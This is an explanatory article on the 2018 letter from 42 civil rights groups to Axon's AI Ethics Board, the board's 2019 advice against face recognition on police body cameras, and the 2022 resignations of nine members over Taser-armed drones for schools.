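# The 2018 civil rights coalition letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board and its aftermath

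## What did the 42 groups ask of Axon's new ethics board in April 2018?

On 26 April 2018, 42 civil rights, civil liberties and community groups sent an open letter to the AI Ethics Board of Axon, the US company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. The board, a panel of outside advisers, first met that day. The groups urged it to declare some police products unethical under any conditions, especially body cameras that recognise faces during an encounter. In 2019 the board advised Axon against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. Nine board members resigned in June 2022 over a drone carrying a Taser. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon cameras.

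### Axon and its board in 2018

Axon was called TASER International until 2017, after the electroshock weapon that built its business. By 2018 it also led the American market for body cameras. When it announced the board, Axon (2018) reported more than 18,000 law enforcement customers in over 100 countries. Of 68 major American police agencies, 38 had bought its cameras, according to Reason's *Police Body Cameras May Get Facial Recognition*. The following week Axon bought a rival, Vievu, and gained five more big cities as customers. On Axon's May 2018 earnings call, Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, still described the market as crowded and named Motorola and Panasonic among its competitors.

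The cameras feed Evidence.com, Axon's cloud service, where police departments store and manage their video. As cameras grew cheaper, Axon looked to software subscriptions for income. MPR News observed that real-time face recognition could help sell them. When an analyst asked about this on Axon's August 2018 earnings call, Smith replied that the feature would likely be "a premium service". Departments that already had Axon cameras would not have needed contracts with new suppliers. Drew Harwell of The Washington Post pointed out in *Facial recognition may be coming to a police body camera near you* (2018) that they could add face recognition much as they install a software update.

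Axon picked the board's first eight members, who included a computer scientist, two privacy specialists, an AI policy researcher, a law professor, two serving heads of police agencies and the president of the Police Foundation. They would be paid and meet twice a year, but would have no veto. Axon's announcement contained nothing about face recognition; the stated goal of its AI work was to free officers from paperwork. But Smith told Harwell the same day that face recognition was "under active consideration", though Axon was not yet building it. Axon repeated to Government Technology, for *If Facial Recognition Comes to Body Cameras, How Will Government Respond?*, that it was not working on face recognition for body cameras. It said that it saw value in the technology and had formed the board first to weigh the risks and benefits.

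So the groups were objecting to a product that did not exist. They were also relying on what Axon had said about the board. Engadget's *Axon opens ethics board to guide its use of AI in body cameras* (2018) reported that a company spokesman, Steve Tuttle, had described the board's ideal result as a set of principles that would put certain uses off-limits.

### What "face recognition" covers

People use "face recognition" for several different tasks, and the argument depends on which of them a camera performs. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) later distinguished three in its first report. Face matching identifies a face by comparing it with a database of known faces, and is what most people mean by face recognition. Face detection only finds that a picture contains a face. Face re-identification picks out the same face again later in the same video, without attaching a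 name to it. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* described a use Axon already had for detection, which was finding faces so that its software could blur them before a department released footage.

Real-time face recognition compares every face in live video against a watch list, which is a database of known faces. The list might hold ten murder suspects, every missing child in a state, or every licensed driver.

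Matching software scores how alike two faces look and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a reported match for someone who is not the person in the database, and a false negative is a missed match for someone who is. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. The choice of threshold therefore affects who bears the errors, which a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show.

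Small error rates also add up when a camera scans everyone. In a hypothetical example, a camera sees 2,000 faces in a shift and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, giving the officer two false alerts. If someone on the watch list walks past once every twenty shifts, the officer will stop or watch about forty wrong people for each right one.

### Who signed, and what they asked for

Three organisations led the effort: the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations; Upturn, which works on technology and social inequality; and the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, a think tank on surveillance law. The Leadership Conference published the text as *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development*. The other signatories included long-established national groups such as the NAACP, the ACLU and the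 National Urban League, digital rights groups (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center), research organisations such as the AI Now Institute, and many local campaigns. Five signatories have "NC", for North Carolina, in their names.

The published list has 42 names. This matches the organisers' press release, *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon's Police Technology*, which names the three leaders and counts 39 others. Upturn, introducing its own copy, wrote that 41 others had joined the three, which would make 44. Someone probably reused the phrase "41 others", which is correct when counting from a single signatory. Segarra (2018), in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*, gave the number as "more than 40". The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed the letter although its technology policy director, Jeremy Gillula,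 had joined the board in a personal capacity. EFF disclosed that he took no part in the letter.

The groups made four demands of the board. One was to state at the outset that certain products are "categorically unethical to deploy", especially real-time face recognition on body cameras, which the groups said Axon "must not offer or enable". Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade* quotes Harlan Yu, Upturn's executive director, who called this drawing "a bright ethical line".

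The groups also challenged the board's make-up. They acknowledged that its members were well respected, but said an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people who live in the most heavily policed communities. They asked the board to consult these people, particularly survivors of mass incarceration and police violence, and the organisations that directly represent them. Axon's list of members did not identify anyone as coming from or representing these communities, although civil rights advocates had declined invitations from Axon.

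The third demand concerned what police do with a product after they buy it. The groups argued that good design prevents some misuse but not enough. Axon could write contracts that forbid unethical uses and let it withdraw a product from a department that breaks the terms. It could also refuse to sell a feature to any department without safeguards that are transparent, enforceable and supported by the affected communities, and it could build public reporting into the products. If none of this would work, the board should advise against developing or selling the product.

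Finally, the groups wanted ethical review for every digital product Axon sold, whether or not it contained AI. They singled out Evidence.com because a leak or misuse of that much police video would endanger officers and civilians. They also singled out Axon Citizen, which the public uses to send tips and evidence to the police, because biased tips could produce biased policing. Another reason for the broader review was that stored video could later be used to develop AI. In August, Smith told investors that Axon was training its models on data from police departments that had opted in.

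### The argument for a permanent ban

In one paragraph of the letter, the groups made five claims against real-time face recognition, not all of which support the same conclusion. A claim that the technology works badly supports waiting until it works better, but the groups went further and wrote that no safeguard could make it fit "ever to be marketable".

**Chilled speech and assembly.** Police already wear body cameras at demonstrations. The Intercept's *Real-Time Face Recognition Threatens to Turn Cops' Body Cameras Into Surveillance Machines* (2017) included a photograph of an officer with an Axon camera at an immigrants' march in Los Angeles. Face matching can turn video of a march into a list of names without an officer stopping anybody, and people who expect to be on the list may stay home. Georgetown Law researchers estimated in 2016 that about 117 million American adults, roughly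 half, were in face recognition databases open to police.

This claim gets stronger as the software improves, because a more accurate system can identify more of the marchers. The groups cited no study of people staying away from protests, however, and the effect must depend on the watch list. A camera that checks for ten murder suspects and instantly deletes every other face would not identify the other marchers. But marchers cannot see which list a camera is using and have to trust the police, so this claim depends on the further claim about safeguards.

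The groups wrote that face recognition will never be perfect, so it will inevitably mistake some innocent people for suspects, and an armed officer may act on the mistake. Both points are sound, but they don't justify a ban on their own, because eyewitnesses and officers working from memory also make mistakes and nobody proposes to ban them. Laura Moy, deputy director of the Georgetown center, made a stronger argument to Harwell by comparing risks with benefits. She said that with an armed officer on the scene, the risks of misidentification will "always" exceed the benefits. Whether that is true depends on error rates, how often the system finds someone dangerous, and what officers do after an alert, all of which can change.

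The groups added that accuracy was likely to differ by race and gender, so fatal mistakes would affect some people more than others. Their footnote cites Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), but *Gender Shades* tested gender classification software, which labels the person in a photograph male or female and does not identify them.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, grouped the faces into the lighter and darker halves of that scale, and ran the photographs through three commercial products. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabelled.

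| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same gap when they looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. This suggests that poor photographs from some countries did not cause the gap. They also expected worse results on images without the steady light and cooperative subjects of parliamentary portraits. That concern applies to body cameras, which officers wear while moving and at night.

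The groups called gender classification "far simpler" than face recognition, evidently to suggest that software that fails at the easier task will also fail at the harder one. That inference is shaky. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) found a mixed relationship. Two photographs of different people were less likely to produce a false positive if the classifier had got the gender wrong in one of them, but people whose photographs received a mixture of right and wrong gender labels had more false negatives.

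The groups had good grounds for the claim but footnoted the wrong study. A 2012 study by Klare and colleagues, which *Gender Shades* cites, had tested face matching itself and found it less accurate for women, Black people and the young. Still, engineers can reduce unequal error, and later tests give evidence of how far they have done so. Unequal error justifies keeping a product off the market until the gap closes.

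The groups feared that an alert telling an officer that the person ahead is on a list could lead the officer to overestimate the danger and use more force than necessary. They wrote "could" here but "would" elsewhere, and gave no evidence. The effect is plausible even when a match is correct, since a person wanted over an unpaid fine poses no special threat. Better accuracy might even make the remaining mistakes worse, if officers learn to trust the alerts. But much depends on design. An alert for a missing child should not make an officer reach for a gun, and a department could limit what alerts display or require a check before an officer acts.

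The groups' demand was permanent only because they claimed that no safeguard would be sufficient, and they did not argue for that claim separately. Its only support is in the letter's opening, where they described a documented history of racial discrimination by police and said that body cameras, sold as tools of transparency, were turning into tools of surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had predicted that change in 2015, as it noted when it signed the letter. There was also a recent example of how camera rules work in practice from a month before the letter, when Sacramento officers muted their body cameras after fatally shooting Stephon Clark, an unarmed Black man.

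The sentence is in some tension with the demand about misuse after sale. If contracts and the threat of withdrawal can restrain police use of other Axon products, a reader may fairly ask why they would fail for face recognition. The groups didn't address this, but there is a reasonable answer. Contract remedies come after the harm. If Axon cut off a department that had used its cameras to identify protesters, the department would still have the names, and withdrawal doesn't help a person whom an officer has shot by mistake. A department or vendor that can quietly add face recognition through a software update can also quietly lengthen a watch list.

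Together, the error claims justify a moratorium with conditions for ending it. The worry about force justifies strict design rules and perhaps a moratorium too. Justifying a permanent ban requires both the claim about surveillance and the claim about safeguards. Combined, they make a serious argument that would hold even if the algorithm were perfect. But that argument is a judgement about police institutions more than about software, and the groups supported it with history but offered no test that could show they were wrong.

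### Rick Smith's reply

Smith accepted a good part of the criticism. He spoke to Harwell of the potential for "bias and misuse", and told NPR's Scott Simon that Axon agreed "philosophically" with the issues the groups had raised. His objection was to ruling the technology out. It was counterproductive, he said in the interview that MPR News carried, to call a technology unethical and say it should never be developed. (The groups had aimed mainly at offering and deploying it, which is a narrower target.)

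Smith's best argument compared machines with officers, who already make life-or-death decisions based on their own perceptions and prejudices and find wanted people by memory or luck. He thought it wrong that catching dangerous people should be "left up to random chance", and believed that better information could reduce prejudice in policing over the coming decades. The comparison is a strong reply to the claim that errors are unavoidable, because it shifts the question to whether the machine errs more than the officer does. He blamed unequal errors on the data developers had used to train their systems, and promised that Axon would take a very hard look before putting anything in the field.

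Smith had less to offer on surveillance. He said that some police forces abuse batons and guns, yet police need them, and that it was "too blunt" to write off a technology because someone might misuse it. The analogy doesn't address the groups' worry about protests, because a baton strikes one person at a time, with that person's knowledge, while surveillance can cover many people without their knowing. Smith hoped that "the right oversight" would protect the average citizen's privacy, but did not say what that oversight would be. He expected some mistakes, as there had been with the Taser, and argued that companies that get such things wrong face serious consequences.

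By August he had come closer to setting conditions for launching face recognition. He told investors that Axon had no team developing it and no launch date, because the software was not yet accurate enough for officers to act on. Axon would "move into commercialization" once it could see the software reaching the necessary accuracy and understood which privacy and accountability controls would make it acceptable to the public. The groups had already said that no such controls exist.

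## What did the board conclude about face recognition in 2019, and did it meet the letter's demands?

In June 2019, fourteen months after the letter, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board published an answer in its first report. The report advised Axon not to develop face matching and reprinted the letter as an attachment. The board agreed with the 42 groups that face recognition should not be used on body cameras in 2019, but left open whether it ever could be.

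### How the board worked

By 2019 the board, still purely advisory, had grown from eight members to eleven. Existing members had suggested and ratified the new members. The board had met three times, usually over two days. Smith and other Axon staff joined the discussions. A subcommittee on face recognition, which also included Axon employees, talked by phone between meetings.

Axon paid travel costs and offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some members took the meeting fee, some refused it and some gave it to charity. When members worried that the meetings were achieving too little, Axon asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was already a board member. The centre drafted agendas, led discussions and helped produce the report, and Axon gave it $20,000 towards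 its expenses. Axon expected the arrangement to make the board more independent. Axon no longer set the agenda, but it was helping to fund the centre that did.

These sums are modest, and the board depended on Axon more heavily for information, since it could only judge products it knew about. At its first meeting it therefore drew up operating principles in which Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, explain how its algorithms worked and how police might misuse them, and describe the training data and its possible biases. Axon employees with concerns could also take them to a board member, Tracy Ann Kosa. The board called Axon "fastidious" about the principles, and Axon's presentations took up so much of the early meetings that little time remained for debate. But in one case the members learned of a product shortly before the meeting at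 which they were to discuss it. They saw no ill intent in this, though the principles set no minimum notice.

In return, members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could not discuss a product in development until Axon made it public, and information about dropped products stayed confidential. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited had declined to join, and the board acknowledged that the agreements were one reason. It said the agreements had produced candid answers from Axon and had not stopped members from speaking publicly about the company. It regretted the advocates' absence and said it had worked to address their concerns.

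The advocates had reason to hesitate, because a board member who opposed a product in development could not warn the public until Axon had announced it, when it might be too late to stop it.

### The case of the driver without a licence

The board wrote a four-step framework for comparing products. Reviewers describe a use without settling the design, assess its benefits, assess its drawbacks, and then look for design features that increase the benefits and reduce the drawbacks. They can repeat steps, but they stop if a proposal has no meaningful benefit. The board did not intend the framework to produce answers mechanically, and it accepted that reasonable people would weigh the same facts differently.

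The members applied it to three hypothetical police uses of face recognition, which they chose as potentially less controversial: finding missing people whose families had registered them, spotting people on a local "most wanted" list, and identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence.

In the driver's case, an officer stops a car and the camera matches the driver's face to confirm who she is. This could spare her a trip to the police station to prove her identity. But the board did not know how often such trips happen. Its police members asked informally and heard that the situation might be common enough. The board wanted a better idea of how often it happens, and a comparison with what officers already do when a driver has no licence.

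The framework's questions about possible harms cover misuse, extra arrests, privacy, bias, openness and legal rights. The board doubted that scanning the driver only with her consent would solve the problem, because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. It cited a study of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina, which found that officers were twice as likely to search Black men by consent as white men.

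The choice of database is also difficult. The board noted that some people prefer a mugshot database because its smaller size limits the system's power, while others object that past arrests were unequal and would rather spread the burden across the population. For this use, though, mugshots would miss every driver whom police had never arrested, so even this apparent convenience would require photographs of nearly everyone who drives.

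Camera design might reduce some of these harms. In 2019 a body camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning throughout a shift, so an officer would probably have to start each match. A department could then require a spoken justification or a supervisor's approval. The board also leaned towards cameras that make a single comparison and keep no image.

The board gave no verdict on any of the three uses, though the exercise showed how many questions even a mild-sounding use raises. All three were among the technology's more sympathetic uses. None involved a demonstration, the groups' hardest case, where they had expected face recognition to silence people.

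### The six conclusions

The board's general conclusions were:

1. Face recognition is not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At the least, it should stay off them until it is far more accurate and works equally well across races, genders and other groups. Only then would the board return to whether the use can ever be ethical.
2. People should discuss false positive and false negative rates instead of "accuracy". How much of each error is tolerable depends on the use.
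3. The board would not endorse face recognition that customers can completely customise.
4. No jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process in which the public can object.
5. Developers should begin with evidence of a benefit. Until they have it, there is no need to discuss costs.
6. Any assessment must take account of how police really work and what the equipment can really do.

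Friedman told NPR's *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* (2019) that the members, who included police chiefs as well as privacy advocates, were unanimous, which gives the conclusions some weight. The board described its central finding, that face recognition performs quite poorly on body cameras, as "our understanding", but it printed no error rates and cited no test. Axon had answered the board's detailed technical questions, so the members may well have had good grounds, but a reader cannot check them.

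The conclusion about real policing has better support. The board pointed out that the vast majority of open warrants in the United States are for low-level offences, so a "most wanted" list could be broader than it sounds. In Ferguson, Missouri, 92% of the arrest warrants the municipal court issued in 2013 were in cases against African Americans. A camera that checked faces against such warrants would reproduce that disparity even if it never misidentified anyone.

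### Why the board preferred error rates to "accuracy"

The board argued that vendors' claims of 99% accuracy mean nothing unless one knows whether the camera is moving, how far away the face is, the angle, the lighting and the computer used. A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, false matches and missed matches.

Face recognition software can have high overall accuracy even when most of its alerts are wrong. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 1,000 faces, one of which belongs to a person on the watch list. The software has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a 90% chance of catching the listed person. On average, it produces about one false alert from the other 999 people and 0.9 true alerts from the listed person. Slightly more than half of all alerts therefore point to the wrong person, although the software classifies 99.89% of the faces correctly. A system that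 never gave an alert would be useless, but its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%, because it would misclassify only the listed person.

A false positive rate also depends on whether one divides by the number of innocent faces scanned or the number of alerts. Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported "false positives above 90 percent" in British police trials. This must mean that over 90% of the alerts were wrong, since no force would keep using software that flagged nine in ten passers-by. In the invented example, the one false alert is 0.1% of the innocent faces and 53% of the alerts.

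The board wanted the threshold to depend on the purpose. In a search for a missing person with dementia, it could imagine good arguments for accepting more false positives to reduce the chance of missing that person. It worried more about false positives with a "most wanted" list, because an alert may prime an officer for a confrontation with someone innocent.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups, which is why the board made equal performance a separate condition. It called such disparities "a complete non-starter". Suppose the 0.1% rate in the example is the average of 0.05% for one half of the crowd and 0.15% for the other. Three-quarters of the false alerts would then fall on the second half.

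### What Axon promised

The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, whether for body cameras or Evidence.com. On 27 June 2019 Smith answered that the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

Smith promised less than the board had asked for, because he ruled out sales of the technology but not its development. He did not mention Evidence.com, and the phrase "at this time" let Axon reverse the decision later without breaking its promise. He added that face matching "deserves further research" and that Axon's AI team would continue to evaluate it and keep the board informed. The Register's *US cop body cam maker says it won't ship face-recog tech* (2019) reported that the ban was not permanent and that Axon would still offer face detection.

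The Policing Project, which staffed the board, announced in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products* that Axon had agreed to the recommendation against development, which goes further than Smith's statement. Mike Wagers, the Axon vice president who acted as its liaison with the board, told NPR that Axon would not move ahead until the board had had "a chance to deliberate around the ethical framework". That condition was much easier to meet than equal error rates, and the board's next meeting was due that September. In December 2025, Smith described the 2019 decision as a pause in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*.

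The promise also did not restrict Axon's customers. NPR pointed out that police could still run their footage through Amazon's Rekognition or other face recognition software. EFF, which had signed the letter, responded that legislators should ban biometric technology on body cameras altogether, because Axon had left open the possibility of adding face recognition later.

### The report against the letter

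The groups had called for a permanent ban on face recognition in live video. The board recommended against using the technology only for the time being, but its recommendation was broader than that ban because it also covered the recorded video in Evidence.com.

The board also accepted much of the groups' reasoning about surveillance. It wrote that even accurate and fair face recognition would make it "far easier for government entities to surveil citizens". It therefore treated accuracy and equal performance as minimum conditions, and meeting them would only reopen the question of whether using the technology was ethical. But the board declined to rule the technology out. It thought the software had great potential to outperform human memory, and it hoped that restricted products and new laws could contain the dangers. It complained that people on different sides of the debate had not engaged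 with one another enough. It did not directly answer the groups' claim that no safeguard would ever be sufficient, or set a test for deciding whether the surveillance problem had been solved.

This omission matters because better software does not ease the surveillance problem. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argued that even perfect software would deter people from approaching the police or attending events where officers are present. The organisation also quoted Smith telling Wired that problems of accuracy and bias "will get solved over time", and someone who expects that would take "not yet" to mean a delay.

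The board fell well short of the demand to centre heavily policed communities, and largely admitted it. It counted "at least one member from affected communities" and said that its membership was less diverse than it should be. The refusals partly explain this. But the groups had also asked the board to consult survivors of incarceration and police violence, which it could have done without giving them seats or having them sign non-disclosure agreements. The board described members' individual efforts to talk to the public and civil rights leaders, but no organised consultation with survivors.

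The board did more to address misuse after sale. At early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how customers used its products or feasibly patrol misuse. Board members repeatedly disputed this and urged Axon to build products that police cannot easily misuse, with audit trails and information that departments can release to the public. They also told Axon that its real customer was the community a department serves. These recommendations match the groups' request for transparency by design. But the groups had warned that design alone was not enough and had proposed contracts that let Axon withdraw a product from an abusive department. The board did not recommend such contracts and looked to government regulation instead.

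The board openly declined to review every digital product because it lacked the time and expertise. It concentrated on AI under consideration or in development, and received only short briefings on a new Taser, a new body camera and an in-car camera system. That was a sensible way to use two meetings a year, but it left the groups' worries about Evidence.com and Axon Citizen largely unexamined.

### How much did the board cause?

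Axon gave up little in June 2019. Smith had already told investors on an August 2018 earnings call that face recognition software was too inaccurate and that no team at Axon was developing it. He also said he wanted to avoid "technical failures with disastrous outcomes" and uses that might make the technology unacceptable to the public in the long term. Axon later told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product.

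Axon had still shown signs of interest in face recognition. Biometric Update's *Kairos refuses contract to provide Axon with facial recognition system* relayed a 2018 report that Kairos, a face recognition company, had declined to supply Axon with its software. In spring 2019 the Financial Times reported three Axon patent filings on face recognition. Axon responded, in Biometric Update's *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras not in development*, that it was working on redacting faces and not on identifying people in real time. Patents and approaches to suppliers show that a company wants to keep an option open, but not that it is about to launch a product.

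The members claimed a larger influence, writing that their deliberations appeared to have caused Axon to "shift directions" in both which products it develops and how it designs them. The examples they could give were smaller, such as training Axon's employees about implicit bias. Their non-disclosure agreements would have prevented them from naming a product that Axon had abandoned on their advice, so the larger claim may be true, but outsiders could not confirm it.

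The timing also doesn't show whether the board influenced Axon. The board first met before Smith's August remarks and may have made him more cautious, but Axon had said on the day of that meeting that it was not building face recognition. Growing political pressure also gave Axon commercial reasons to wait, whatever its advisers thought. San Francisco banned city use of the technology in May 2019, and California legislators were considering a bill to keep it off police body cameras.

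The board's clearest contribution was to turn a remark to investors into a public commitment and to add a standard, equal performance across groups, that Smith had not mentioned on the August call. Outsiders could judge a later launch by that standard. But the board's 2019 advice did not require Axon to drop any product in development, so the board had not yet shown that it could stop something Axon was determined to build.

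## Why did nine board members resign in 2022, and what did it change?

Nine members resigned from the board on 6 June 2022, four days after Axon announced that it would develop Taser-carrying drones for schools. A majority of the board had just advised against a much smaller trial with police, and Axon had given members about two days' notice of the new plan. Axon paused the project but did not abandon the idea, and the board soon disbanded.

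### What the board achieved before the dispute

After its face recognition report, the board turned to licence plate readers, cameras that record passing number plates with the time and place. Axon had announced plans to sell them. In October 2019, the Policing Project reported, the board warned that cheap readers from Axon could sharply increase police use of a technology that many places barely regulate. A misread plate could lead officers to stop the wrong car, and police could use old records to work out innocent drivers' habits. The board made 15 recommendations for keeping the benefits while reducing these harms, according to Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. Axon later accepted nearly all of the board's advice on Fleet 3, its first product with a plate reader, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*.

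In 2020 the board also reviewed, and was able to stop, a minor new feature for Axon Citizen, the public tip service that the 42 groups had singled out in their letter. It would have let people capture web pages and social media posts and send them straight to the police as evidence. Members worried, among other things, about anonymity and about people who submit evidence of police misconduct. Axon discontinued the feature or, in the narrower wording of Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, disconnected it from Axon Citizen.

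Board members kept telling Axon to treat communities, not police departments, as its customers. In response, Axon hired a vice president of community impact and set up the Community Advisory Coalition, a group of community leaders who commented on Axon's products. This partly met the letter's demand that Axon listen to heavily policed communities, though the coalition was separate from the board.

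The nine wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions". They gave no examples, possibly because of their non-disclosure agreements.

### A year spent on a narrower drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), which the nine former members published with the Policing Project, is the fullest account of the board's review. Everyone who wrote it had resigned from the board or worked with those who had, but it also includes the arguments of the members who wanted the pilot.

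The Taser that police carried at the time reached 25 feet at most, and officers usually had to stand closer to hit reliably. If a suspect has a weapon, officers often use a gun instead. The board reviewed only that situation, in which a Taser-equipped drone might save the suspect's life and keep officers out of danger. Several members thought that using the drones against protesters or on the border did not deserve further discussion.

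Members first designed the safest pilot they could. They then voted on whether it should go ahead, assuming that Axon would meet all their conditions. These included:

- A human must decide on each use of the Taser, and the drone must never carry a lethal weapon.
- The Taser stays locked until a supervisor confirms that firing it would comply with law and policy.
- Local legislators must authorise the drone, and the department must ban every use that its policy does not expressly allow.
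- The operator must be at the scene and, unless it would be unsafe, have both the drone and the suspect in sight.
- The department must investigate every use and publish a report, and the public must have access to the video.
- Independent auditors must check any aiming software for racial and other bias.
- Axon must vet its customers and be able to disable the drone if a department misuses it.

In 2018 the 42 groups asked for a power like the one in the last condition, but the board did not recommend it in 2019.

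In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four supporters argued that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, that the drone could substantially reduce that number, and that the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. Some gave particular weight to the requirement for democratic approval.

The eight opponents accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies. The legal doctrine of qualified immunity protects officers from many lawsuits, and when a suit succeeds, officers almost never pay the damages themselves. Members had designed the pilot for an ideal department, but the United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and a successful pilot could lead to sales to many of them. Axon also could not vet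 individual officers by vetting their employers. A study found that in an average year, Florida police agencies employed almost 1,100 officers whom another agency had fired.

The 42 groups had made a similar argument about face recognition, that safeguards fail because of the institutions that must apply them. The majority gave more evidence for this than the groups had. But they opposed armed drones only until policing had dealt with these problems, while the groups had opposed real-time face recognition permanently.

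### Would an armed drone replace gunfire?

The members identified other risks. An operator who sees people only as figures on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them. American law judges police force partly by the danger an officer reasonably perceives on the spot, and a remote pilot may face none. Hackers could take over a drone, or wind could throw off its aim. Police might send drones disproportionately into Black and brown neighbourhoods, and Axon's competitors might sell armed drones without the safeguards.

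The case for the drone depended on police using it in place of guns, and the evidence for that was thin. At the board's request, Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers change how often police use force. Friedman and colleagues reported that only three studies addressed cause and effect:

- In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. Incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
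- In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of stronger force, but only in a training exercise with no real danger.
- In a British study, police used force 23% more often on shifts with Taser-equipped officers. The researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random, so more aggressive officers may have volunteered for them first.

Some members also saw little need for the drone outside the United States. In the latest year for which they had figures, police killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales.

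Axon offered a much more hopeful estimate in 2023. Using The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, it calculated that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of cases. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup's reporters asked about it for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

Even without the analysis, the 57% figure has clear limits. Axon also estimated that a better handheld Taser could avert about 40% of fatal shootings, and that the handheld and drone together could avert up to 72%, so the drone would add about 32 percentage points. The 57% is also the share of shootings in which police could have used a drone. To prevent one, a drone would have to be nearby, arrive in time and hit its target, and the officers would have to hold their fire. The Chicago study gives some reason to doubt that officers would do so.

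### From Uvalde to the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited more than an hour before confronting him.

One week later, on 31 May, an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that Axon would develop Taser drones and present them as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency video meeting that night. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman repeatedly urged Axon not to go ahead.

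Axon announced a three-part plan on Thursday 2 June. Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) lists the parts as live links between school cameras and the police, virtual reality training for officers, and small Taser drones with a human operator who would make every decision to fire. Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024. The drones might wait in school ceilings until someone raised the alarm.

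Far down in the announcement, Axon acknowledged that before the shootings most of the board had voted against police use of such drones, and said it had asked members to revisit the subject. Hours later it tweeted the board's response. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which carries the Associated Press reports, describes the response as a unanimous statement of concern in which members called Axon's decision "deeply regrettable".

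On Friday 3 June, Smith took questions on Reddit. He conceded that drones in schools "can sound nuts" and suggested that they could travel through vents.

News reports disagree about when Axon announced the pause. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates it to Sunday 5 June. The Associated Press dates it to Monday 6 June, when the nine published their resignation statement. The public may have heard about the pause first, but Axon already knew of at least some resignations, because Smith said in the announcement that it was unfortunate that "some members" had "chosen to withdraw". The former members later wrote that Axon had paused the project in light of the resignations, which fits this order. Smith himself credited the wider discussion with giving Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues.

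Most accounts give the board twelve members, so three stayed. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) counts thirteen, which would mean four stayed. Neither Barrett nor the Associated Press reported why they did. The board's two former police chiefs did not resign, and Smith said on Reddit that they had supported the drone proposal. But the statement of concern was unanimous, so the members who stayed had evidently joined it.

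### The product and the duty to consult

The nine had two complaints, the first about the product. They had reviewed a Taser-equipped drone that police would bring to a confrontation with an armed person, but Axon was now proposing to keep drones in schools and other public places, with live camera surveillance. They saw no realistic chance that this would stop mass shootings, because attackers often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone cannot fly through a closed door. Axon proposed cutting openings in the doors to let the drones through.

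The former members also feared that schools would use the cameras for everyday discipline, and noted that Black students are four times more likely to attend a heavily monitored school. Axon's announcement stressed that each camera's owner would decide when to share the video. But it also quoted the chief executive of Fusus, Axon's partner for the camera links, as saying that human and AI monitoring could identify a threat before anyone fired a shot. That would require people or software to watch the cameras constantly.

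The resigning members also complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult the board. Opposition to any armed police drone cannot explain all nine resignations, because Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser, resigned despite having voted for the police pilot. But she did object to the school version, saying in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that it seemed "fanciful" and not fully thought through.

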